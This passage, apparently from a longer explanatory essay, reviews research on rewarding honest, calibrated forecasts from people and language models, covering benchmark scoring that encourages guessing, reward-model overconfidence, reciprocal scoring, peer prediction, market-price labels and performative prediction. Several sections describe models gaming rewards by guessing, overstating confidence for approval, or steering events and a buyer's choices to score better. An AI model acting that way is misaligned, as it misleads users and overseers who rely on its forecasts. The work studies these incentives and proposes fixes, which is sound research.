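A developer can change the reward more easily than an audience of millions can agree to keep records and follow only accurate forecasters. If a chatbot's forecasts become too bold, its developer can base their reward on the Brier score instead of raters' choices. But the developer also sells the chatbot to people who may enjoy confident answers, so it may have the same mixed motives as a bank that employs analysts.

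### Do right-or-wrong tests teach models to guess?

Tests, like raters, can encourage false confidence. Kalai and colleagues argue that models keep making things up partly because developers judge them on tests that give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". On such a test, a model with a 10% chance of guessing someone's birthday correctly would average 0.1 points by guessing and zero by answering "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests, and nine gave no credit for "I don't know".

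They suggest deducting points for wrong answers and telling the model how many. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses L points and "I don't know" earns zero, a model with probability p of being right expects

p − (1 − p) × L

from answering. This is above zero only if p is greater than L/(1 + L). With a penalty of 3 points, the model should answer only if it is more than 75% sure. At 70%, it would lose an average of 0.2 points by answering, and at 80% it would gain 0.2. (The 2025 paper prints a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold, but its own formula gives 3.)

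OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a web article on the same work, compares two models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. Per 100 questions, o4-mini got 24 right and 75 wrong, while GPT-5-thinking-mini got 22 right and 26 wrong and declined to answer 52. The table shows their total points under different penalties.

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Answer only if more than | o4-mini | GPT-5-thinking-mini | Always "I don't know" |
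|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% sure | 24 | 22 | 0 |
| 1 | 50% sure | −51 | −4 | 0 |
| 3 | 75% sure | −201 | −56 | 0 |

Without a penalty, the model that was wrong almost three times as often comes first. But GPT-5-thinking-mini would also have done better under either penalty by never answering, because more than half of the answers it gave were wrong. (Nobody had told the models about a penalty.)

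In a later version of the work, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of including the scoring rules in the question. They gave 4,326 SimpleQA questions to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They also tried a simple way to reduce errors, in which the model generates two answers and declines to respond if they disagree.

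On the ordinary test, this method lowered GPT-5's accuracy from 49% to 42%, so a developer who cared only about accuracy would reject it. With a stated penalty of 1 point, it raised GPT-5's average score from 0.18 to 0.30. When told there was no penalty, the model used its second answer to choose the better guess, and its score rose slightly, from 0.50 to 0.51. All four models showed the same pattern.

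Stating the penalty made models decline to answer more often, but not often enough. Without the double-answer method, all four models had negative average scores when the penalty was 3 or 9 points.

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that real users rarely say how sure they want a model to be, so a test that states a confidence threshold is unlike ordinary use. They also note that sorting answers into right, wrong and "I don't know" leaves out useful replies such as "I would guess 7 March". In their account, tests aren't the only cause of errors. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear just once, they expect a pretrained model to make up at least about 20% of birthdays, whatever tests developers use later.

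The argument also explains guessing better than it explains false certainty. A right-or-wrong test usually gives "probably 7 March, but I'm only 10% sure" the same credit as a flat "7 March". The model loses points for refusing to guess but not for admitting that it is guessing, so something else, such as raters' tastes, must explain why models so often leave out the admission. The experiment shows that a different test could lead developers to choose different techniques, but it doesn't measure how much past tests contributed to the problem.

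A single penalty, like the editor's hit-counting, doesn't reward an exact probability. The 2026 study also describes the scoring as 1 point for a right answer, none for a wrong one and t points for declining, which is one row of Healy's choice list. Repeating the question at 100 evenly spaced values of t would recreate the whole list, which does reward an exact probability.

### Can developers repair the reward?

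Leng and colleagues tried two fixes. The first retrains the reward model on answers with random confidence scores, so that it rewards high confidence on answers that raters chose and low confidence on answers they rejected. The second removes the confidence score before the reward model evaluates the answer. It then adds a bonus for high confidence if the answer's reward is above the recent average, or for low confidence if it is below.

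The table shows results for Llama3-8B on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge. The ranking column gives the chance that a right answer had higher stated confidence than a wrong one.

| Training | Accuracy | ECE | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 71.8% | 0.208 | 58.9% |
| Ordinary reward model sees confidence | 77.5% | 0.222 | 51.1% |
| Retrained reward model | 77.1% | 0.121 | 55.7% |
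| Confidence removed, then bonus | 77.0% | 0.046 | 58.4% |

Both repairs greatly reduced calibration error with almost no loss of accuracy. But the model's confidence still did little to distinguish right answers from wrong ones, because its ranking score was close to the 50% expected by chance.

The bonus also has the same flaw as the linear score. Reporting 100% confidence maximizes the expected bonus when an answer is expected to score above average, and reporting zero maximizes it when the answer is expected to score below average. The good calibration may therefore depend on training stopping before the model reaches those extremes. The scores come from the reward model, so an above-average answer may still be false.

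A developer can also correct a model's confidence after training, without changing what that training rewards. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) does this with further training aimed at calibration. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) uses a pretrained model's confidence as a guide and doesn't need correct answers to learn from. It reduced GPT-4o's calibration error from 0.21 to 0.07 with the help of a much smaller model.

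Mixing an outcome reward with a preference reward reduces exaggeration but doesn't remove it. Suppose the model earns the negative Brier score plus 0.002 points of approval for each percentage point it adds to its forecast. If it believes the probability is 70%, it does best by reporting 80%. Halving the weight on approval lowers its best report to 75%. This closely resembles the conflict between accuracy and approval that Lovén and Tarkoma analysed. The right weight would depend on how strongly raters respond to the forecast, which a developer would have to measure.

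It would be safer for the developer to reward the probability only for accuracy, then delete it before raters judge the explanation. Rewarding a model based on outcomes can improve its calibration. Afifi and colleagues found that training on outcomes reduced their model's calibration error from 0.185 to 0.128 when it searched for evidence, and from 0.170 to 0.103 when it couldn't search.

Even if raters don't see the probability, they could reward an explanation for saying that rain is "almost certain". Because the same model writes both parts, it could then become overconfident in its probabilities too. To prevent this, the developer could fix the probability first and have a separate model write the explanation. The developer could then show readers the explanation without the number and ask what probability it suggests. If the forecast is 70% and readers typically say 90%, the explanation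 is too confident, and the developer can penalize it without waiting for the outcome.

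## What if the outcome comes late, never, or depends on the forecast?

Nobody can use a scoring rule to pay a forecaster until the outcome is known. If she forecasts how many people pandemics will kill over the next century, she won't live long enough to be paid. If she forecasts how many lives a mask mandate would save, nobody will ever observe the answer, because the country can't both adopt the mandate and go without it. And if people act on her forecast, they may change the outcome that determines her pay.

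### Predicting what good forecasters will say

*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes scoring forecasts against other people's forecasts instead of the outcome. The organiser recruits forecasters with strong records, divides them into two teams that can't communicate, and pays each forecaster more the closer her forecast is to the other team's median. The hope is that the best way to predict what careful people will forecast is to study the question carefully.

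Their first study tested the idea on questions whose answers would become known. In June 2021, 1,284 online participants predicted ten quantities for the end of the month, such as the oil price and the number of new COVID-19 cases in India. They gave a central forecast for each quantity and four other values to show their uncertainty. In each of three groups, five people won $100. In one group, the winners were the people whose forecasts were closest to the outcomes. In another, they were the people whose forecasts were closest to those of a panel of 17 superforecasters. In the third, they were drawn at random.

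The table shows each group's median error, so lower numbers are better. Zero is the average error of the group with random prizes, and one unit is that group's standard deviation.

| Group | Error, central forecast | Error, all five values | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random prizes | −0.34 | −0.32 | 37 minutes |
| Prizes for matching outcomes | −0.53 | −0.61 | 41 minutes |
| Prizes for matching superforecasters | −0.52 | −0.51 | 44 minutes |
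| Superforecasters | −0.87 | −0.82 | 135 minutes |

For central forecasts, reciprocal scoring worked about as well as scoring against outcomes, and for the full set of values it worked slightly worse. But the superforecasters were competing for prizes based on the outcomes, so the reciprocal group had to match forecasts from people who still had an incentive to be accurate.

The second study removed that tie. In August 2020, two teams of about a dozen proven forecasters predicted US deaths from COVID-19, first with no sudden change of policy and then under each of 13 policies or bundles of policies. Karger and colleagues took the difference as the number of lives a policy would save. The two teams ranked the policies similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.83 for deaths in 2020. They thought a bundle of a mask mandate, free masks and a three-week stay-at-home order would save the most lives,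 over 40,000 that year.

The teams may have agreed because they were right, or because they had read the same news and epidemiological models. Their forecasts without a policy change are the only ones anyone can check directly, and those were too low. The median forecast for 2020 was 280,000 deaths, but the actual number was just under 379,000. For 2021 it was about 110,000, but the country had passed 300,000 by the end of September. Later research supported some of the policy rankings, such as the low one for banning gatherings of more than 50 people. It found only weak evidence for stay-at-home orders, which the forecasters had ranked as the best single policy. However, the orders they considered were stricter than most real ones.

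Reciprocal scoring rewards an error that everyone shares. Suppose a forecaster believes 80%, expects the other team's median to be 60%, and loses $100 times the squared gap between her report and that median. If she is right about the median, she loses $4 by reporting her own belief and nothing by reporting 60%. Karger and colleagues reply that forecasters with excellent records have little reason to expect bias in one another. They also recommend large teams that share information. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that they all miss it is about 0.5%.

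A shared starting belief distorts reports even when forecasters are unbiased. The economist from the earlier example gives equal weight to everyone's starting belief of 2% growth and her own evidence for 4%, so she believes 3%. She expects other people's evidence to point to 3% on average. If they report honestly, they will say about 2.5%, so that is her best report too. But the others can reason the same way, which lowers her best report to 2.25%. If everyone keeps reasoning this way, they all end up reporting 2%, and the reports no longer reflect anyone's private evidence. The theoretical model in *Reciprocal Scoring* avoids this by assuming that forecasters have no shared starting belief.

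Real forecasters seem to stop well short of this, perhaps because they also care about being right. Of the 19 who completed a survey after the second study, 12 said they had always reported exactly what they believed. The other seven said they had sometimes reported forecasts that differed from their beliefs, by about 15% on average.

### Peer prediction

Reciprocal scoring is a form of peer prediction, which pays people by comparing their answers with one another's. It needs a panel of proven forecasters, but other forms can work with ordinary participants. Suppose Anna and Ben each label a list of events "likely" or "unlikely". Anna earns $1 if her label for one event matches Ben's. The organiser then compares her label for a second event with Ben's label for a third, and charges her $1 if those match.

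If half the events really are likely, and each of them labels an event correctly 80% of the time by reading carefully, their labels match on the same event 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2) and on different events 50% of the time, so Anna earns an average of 18 cents. If she labels everything "likely", she earns nothing on average, whether or not the other does the same. The charge for matching on different events therefore removes the reward for agreeing by giving every event the same label.

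The method still rewards people for relying on whatever they have in common, even if it has nothing to do with the event. Suppose Anna and Ben both write "likely" when the event's name starts with a letter from A to M, as half the names do, and "unlikely" otherwise. They always match on the same event and match half the time on different ones, so each earns 50 cents, far more than they would by reading.

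*The Effectiveness of Peer Prediction in Long-Term Forecasting* (Mandal, Radanović and Parkes, 2020) adapted this method to probabilities and compared it with scoring-rule pay. Over a week in October 2018, 891 online workers in four groups forecast 18 events, such as whether Bitcoin would trade above $6,500 that Saturday. All four groups could expect the same average pay. The table gives scores as 1 minus the Brier score, so higher is better. Each group's combined forecast averages the forecasts of the 75 workers who updated most often, then moves that average closer to 0 or 1.

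| Payment | Average worker | Combined forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score, after the outcome | 0.725 | 0.872 |
| Peer prediction, daily | 0.720 | 0.834 |
| Brier score, plus daily news of one's peer-prediction rank | 0.726 | 0.891 |
| Half Brier score, half peer prediction | 0.717 | 0.851 |

Workers who received daily peer payments came back more often and updated more, but they didn't forecast better. The differences in both columns could be due to chance, but on easy questions the two groups with peer payments did significantly worse under some methods of combining forecasts. Mandal and colleagues suspect that the payments encouraged needless changes. They recommend using peer prediction for feedback and paying for accuracy instead. The average worker in every group scored below the 0.75 that anyone can get by always saying 50%, so we can learn little about skilled forecasters from this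 experiment.

### Market prices as training labels

A developer who wants to train a model on events that haven't happened yet can use a prediction market's current price in place of the outcome. The price is available at once and is a much less noisy label. If the true chance of an event is 70%, an outcome label of 1 or 0 misses it by 30 or 70 percentage points, while a price of 65 cents misses it by five. A developer would have to average the outcomes of 84 such events to get a typical error that small.

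But averaging doesn't remove a consistent error in the market price. If the price is 60% whenever the evidence supports 70%, a model rewarded for matching the price does best by forecasting 60%. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* describes the choice between outcomes and prices as a tradeoff between variance and bias, and lists herding and thin trading among the sources of bias. A model trained on prices can still beat the market if the market's errors are random, because it can't learn errors it can't predict.

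In *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, an Oxford thesis released as a paper in June 2026, Levy tested both kinds of label. The first test used school maths problems with answers between 25 and 75. One version of a small model earned more reward the closer it came to the correct answer. For another, Levy treated the correct answer as a percentage probability, used it to draw an outcome of 0 or 100, and rewarded the model for coming close to that outcome. After 512 problems, the first version gave the right answer about 75% of the time and the second about 65%. A third version, rewarded only for using the right format, reached about 67.5%, so the second version had learned nothing useful from the noisy outcomes.

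Levy then trained models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters on the prices of the 512 most heavily traded Polymarket questions, with a short news summary for each. Each model's score was the log score it would get on average if each event happened with the probability given by its price. The smallest model improved from −1.66 to −0.42, and the larger ones ended at about the same score. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much larger model without this training, scored −0.62.

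This shows that a small model can learn to imitate market prices, but not that it forecasts events better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Levy compared the forecasts with market prices rather than outcomes, and the small models had been trained to match such prices. Claude improved much more than the small models when given longer news summaries.

Training on outcomes failed in the thesis. Models trained on resolved questions from two forecasting sites ended up forecasting 50% every time. Levy attributes this to noise, but these models also had different questions from the models trained on prices, and had to look up their own evidence in old versions of Wikipedia articles. Levy also used standard GRPO, which divides by the standard deviation, and wrote in an October 2026 note that this division weakens the outcome-based results. It probably hurt only the models trained on outcomes, because a price,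 like the answer to a maths problem, gives each forecast a fixed reward. Other researchers, including Afifi and colleagues, have since trained models successfully on outcomes.

*Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) recommends training on market prices as well as outcomes, since a model trained only on prices will struggle to surpass the market. If half the penalty is the Brier score against the outcome and half is the squared gap from the price, a model whose own estimate is 70% when the price is 60 cents gets its best expected score by reporting 65%. The paper also suggests showing the model the price as evidence. If the developer then scores the model only on outcomes, it does best by reporting its actual estimate, and it can learn when to rely on the price.

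### Checking forecasts against one another

Forecasts of related events must be consistent with each other, and anyone can check this before the outcome is known. Suppose a forecaster gives each of two rival parties a 60% chance of winning the same election. For 60 cents each, someone could sell her two bets, one on each party, that pay $1 if that party wins. The seller would collect $1.20 and pay out at most $1.

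In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024), Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues built ten such checks and measured each violation by the profit a bettor could guarantee from it. OpenAI's o1-mini was clearly inconsistent on more than half of the question pairs about an event and its opposite. Models that violated the checks less also tended to have better Brier scores. The correlation was strongest for a check on conditional forecasts, which requires the chance of A times the chance of B given A to equal the chance of both A and B. It was 0.92 on questions from forecasting sites and 0.71 on questions generated from news. For the check on opposites, the correlation was 0.60 on the forecasting-site questions and −0.36 on the news questions.

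These correlations come from a small number of models, and stronger models may be better at both tasks. Paleka and colleagues therefore tried to improve GPT-4o-mini's forecasts by making them consistent. The adjusted forecasts were more consistent on the checks used for the adjustment, but they were not reliably more consistent on other checks or reliably more accurate.

An example shows why the benefit is so small. Suppose a model gives rain a 50% chance and dry weather a 60% chance. Changing these to 45% and 55% lowers, and so improves, the total of the two Brier scores by only 0.005, whether or not it rains. If it does rain, the forecast for rain alone gets worse.

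Consistent forecasts can also be badly wrong. A forecaster who gives a 90% chance of rain and a 10% chance of dry weather in a desert is consistent. Always saying 50% passes several of the ten checks, but it fails the conditional one, because a 50% chance of one event and a 50% chance of a second given the first imply a 25% chance of both. A model could pass that check too by treating unrelated events as coin tosses and saying 25% for both happening. If consistency were the only reward, a model could learn the rules of probability without learning anything about the world.

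Consistency is more useful as a warning. Paleka and colleagues published 3,000 consistency checks on questions that resolve by 2028, which can reveal a poor forecaster years before the outcomes are known.

### When the forecast changes the event

In the cases so far, the forecast has not affected the outcome. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) uses the term "performative prediction" for cases where it does. For example, if a lender's model predicts who will repay, applicants may change their finances to get a better prediction.

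Suppose a newspaper publishes a forecast, p, of the chance that a bank will suffer a run, in which depositors rush to withdraw their money. A higher forecast makes more depositors withdraw, and the true chance of a run becomes 0.2 + 0.7p. The only forecast that matches the true chance after publication is two-thirds, because 0.2 + 0.7 × 2/3 = 2/3, but that forecast doesn't earn the best Brier score.

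| Published forecast | Resulting chance of a run | Expected Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 0.200 |
| 50% | 55% | 0.250 |
| 67% | 67% | 0.222 |
| 80% | 76% | 0.184 |
| 100% | 90% | 0.100 |

The forecaster does best by announcing that a run is certain, which makes one very likely. Her forecast is then 10 points too high, which adds only 0.01 to her expected score (lower is better), but the outcome becomes much easier to predict, which lowers the score by 0.132. The scoring rule therefore rewards her for steering the event even if she has no financial stake in the bank. The log score has the same fault, although her best forecast under it is about 96% rather than 100%, which makes the chance of a run 87%.

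*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) proves that for every strictly proper rule, there are cases where the best-scoring forecast differs from the only self-consistent one. It also proves that, under mild assumptions, a best-scoring forecast between 0% and 100% is almost never self-consistent.

The distortion is smaller when the forecaster has less influence. If her forecast can move the chance of a run only between 60% and 80%, the self-consistent forecast is 75%. Under the Brier score, she gets her best expected score by saying 83%, which makes the true chance 77%.

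### Can a different scoring rule prevent steering?

In theory, a buyer can get nearly accurate forecasts on yes-or-no questions if he knows a limit on how strongly the forecasts affect the event. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that some proper scoring rule then brings the best forecast, meaning the one with the highest expected score, as close as he likes to the resulting chance. Their scoring curve rises exponentially. In the bank example, a steep enough curve makes 70% the best forecast, and the chance of a run is then 69%.

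This guarantee makes the incentives very uneven. With that curve, a forecaster who believes 67% loses over 100,000 times as much from a small misstatement as one who believes 50%. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that any rule with such a guarantee has this defect, which gets exponentially worse as the buyer demands more accuracy. A buyer would have to offer a person millions of dollars at one belief and a few cents at another, and a model trained this way might barely learn to forecast events with probabilities near 50%.

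For three or more outcomes, they prove that no proper rule can make the error arbitrarily small. They also simulate 948 random cases with five outcomes under the Brier score. The best-scoring forecast differed from the resulting probabilities by an average of 0.10, measured as the square root of the summed squared gaps.

Changing how the model learns works better than changing the scoring rule. Suppose the newspaper's model forecasts a 50% chance of a bank run, and that forecast makes the actual chance 55%. The developer treats the 55% as fixed and trains the model to match it. The new forecast makes the chance 58.5%, the next makes it about 61%, and the forecasts approach 67%. The developer never rewards the model for its effect on depositors. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that several learning methods of this kind lead to self-consistent forecasts under suitable conditions.

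A self-consistent forecast can still do harm. In one example, forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% for a bank run are all self-consistent. With repeated training of this kind, a model that starts just below 60% moves toward 10%, while one that starts just above it moves toward 90%. Both end up giving honest forecasts, but the second model's forecast makes a bank run much more likely.

Training on past events also gives a model no reward for steering, because its forecast can't change what has already happened. But Hudson (2024) points out in *Joint Scoring Rules* that the model might still steer later, if it learns to search for whichever forecast will score best and keeps doing so once its forecasts affect events.

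### Forecasts for choosing between actions

A buyer can avoid some of these effects by asking what would happen under each action he might take. But if he uses the answers to choose, the forecaster can influence the choice, and the buyer will see only the outcome of the action he picks.

Othman and Sandholm (2010) give an example with two actions, which we can think of as funding one of two projects. The first has a 50% chance of success and the second 25%. The buyer funds whichever has the higher forecast and pays the expert by the log score on that project alone. If she reports honestly, the buyer funds the first, and her expected score is −0.69. If she claims that the first has only a 20% chance, the buyer funds the second, and her expected score rises to −0.56. She scores better because the second project, though less likely to succeed, is easier to predict, and her false forecast for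 the first is never scored because that project isn't funded.

They prove that when the buyer always takes the action with the best forecast, no symmetric scoring rule (one that treats success and failure alike) gives the expert good incentives. Some asymmetric rules do. For example, Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer showed in 2020 that the buyer can let the expert choose the action and pay her in proportion to how good the outcome is for him, but he must be able to say how much each outcome is worth to him.

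Chen, Kash and colleagues (2011), in *Decision Markets with Good Incentives*, offer a solution based on chance. Suppose the buyer funds the project with the better forecast 90% of the time and the other one 10% of the time, and divides the expert's score by the probability of the choice he made. The two projects then count equally in her expected pay, however he ranks them:

0.9 × (first score / 0.9) + 0.1 × (second score / 0.1) = first score + second score.

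She can no longer gain by changing his choice, so she does best by being honest about both. But the buyer must sometimes take an action he believes is worse, which is unacceptable if that action is a dangerous treatment. Making such choices rarer doesn't fully solve this, because he must then multiply the payment by a larger number, and a developer would need far more data to train a model on them. Wang and Pfeiffer (2022), in *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems*, used scoring rules of this type to train simulated agents that held different pieces of information, but they didn't test language models.

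### Making predictors compete

Hudson proposes a solution that doesn't require the buyer to take bad actions. At least two predictors forecast the result of every action, and each one's reward is its own score minus the average score of the others. If one predictor steers the buyer toward an easily predicted action, all the scores rise equally, so its reward doesn't change.

In the example with two projects, suppose one predictor says that the first project has a 20% chance of success and the other honestly says 50%. The buyer goes by the more favourable forecast for each project, so he funds the first. The dishonest predictor's expected score is then 0.22 lower than its rival's. If both say 20%, either can gain an expected 0.22 by switching to 50%. They can't both gain by colluding, because their rewards always add up to zero.

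Hudson proves that, in every equilibrium, the buyer takes the action he would choose if he knew the true probabilities, and the forecasts for that action are honest. Among symmetric rules, only this kind of competition can achieve that. The proof's main weakness is that it assumes all the predictors know the true probabilities. Two real predictors with different evidence, or the same mistaken belief, might not correct each other.

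The same idea helps with the bank run. Suppose the newspaper publishes the average of two forecasts. If one predictor says 67% and the other says 100%, the published figure is 83% and the chance of a run is 78%. The predictor that said 100% has an expected Brier score of 0.217, worse than its rival's 0.183, so it no longer gains by steering the outcome.

Hudson also tested competition on small neural networks in an artificial world with eight actions and eight possible outcomes. During training, Hudson deliberately let the networks learn from their effect on the buyer's choice. With ordinary scoring, they became more accurate about whichever action the buyer took but less accurate across all actions, and the buyer's results stopped improving. With competition, overall accuracy and the buyer's results kept rising. Competition also removed much of the manipulation from networks that had already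 learned it. It worked best when the two competing forecasts came from the same network with different parts randomly switched off.

Hudson argues that incentives like these are unlikely to arise by accident. But GRPO without the division is already similar, since it compares each chain's score with the group's average. If the developer scores the whole group against one outcome, a chain that makes that outcome easier to predict also helps the chains it competes with. This protection against steering disappears if each chain's forecast produces its own outcome, as it could in a simulation where a separate buyer follows each forecast. A chain that steers its buyer toward a predictable choice would then outscore the honest chains, and training would make steering more common.
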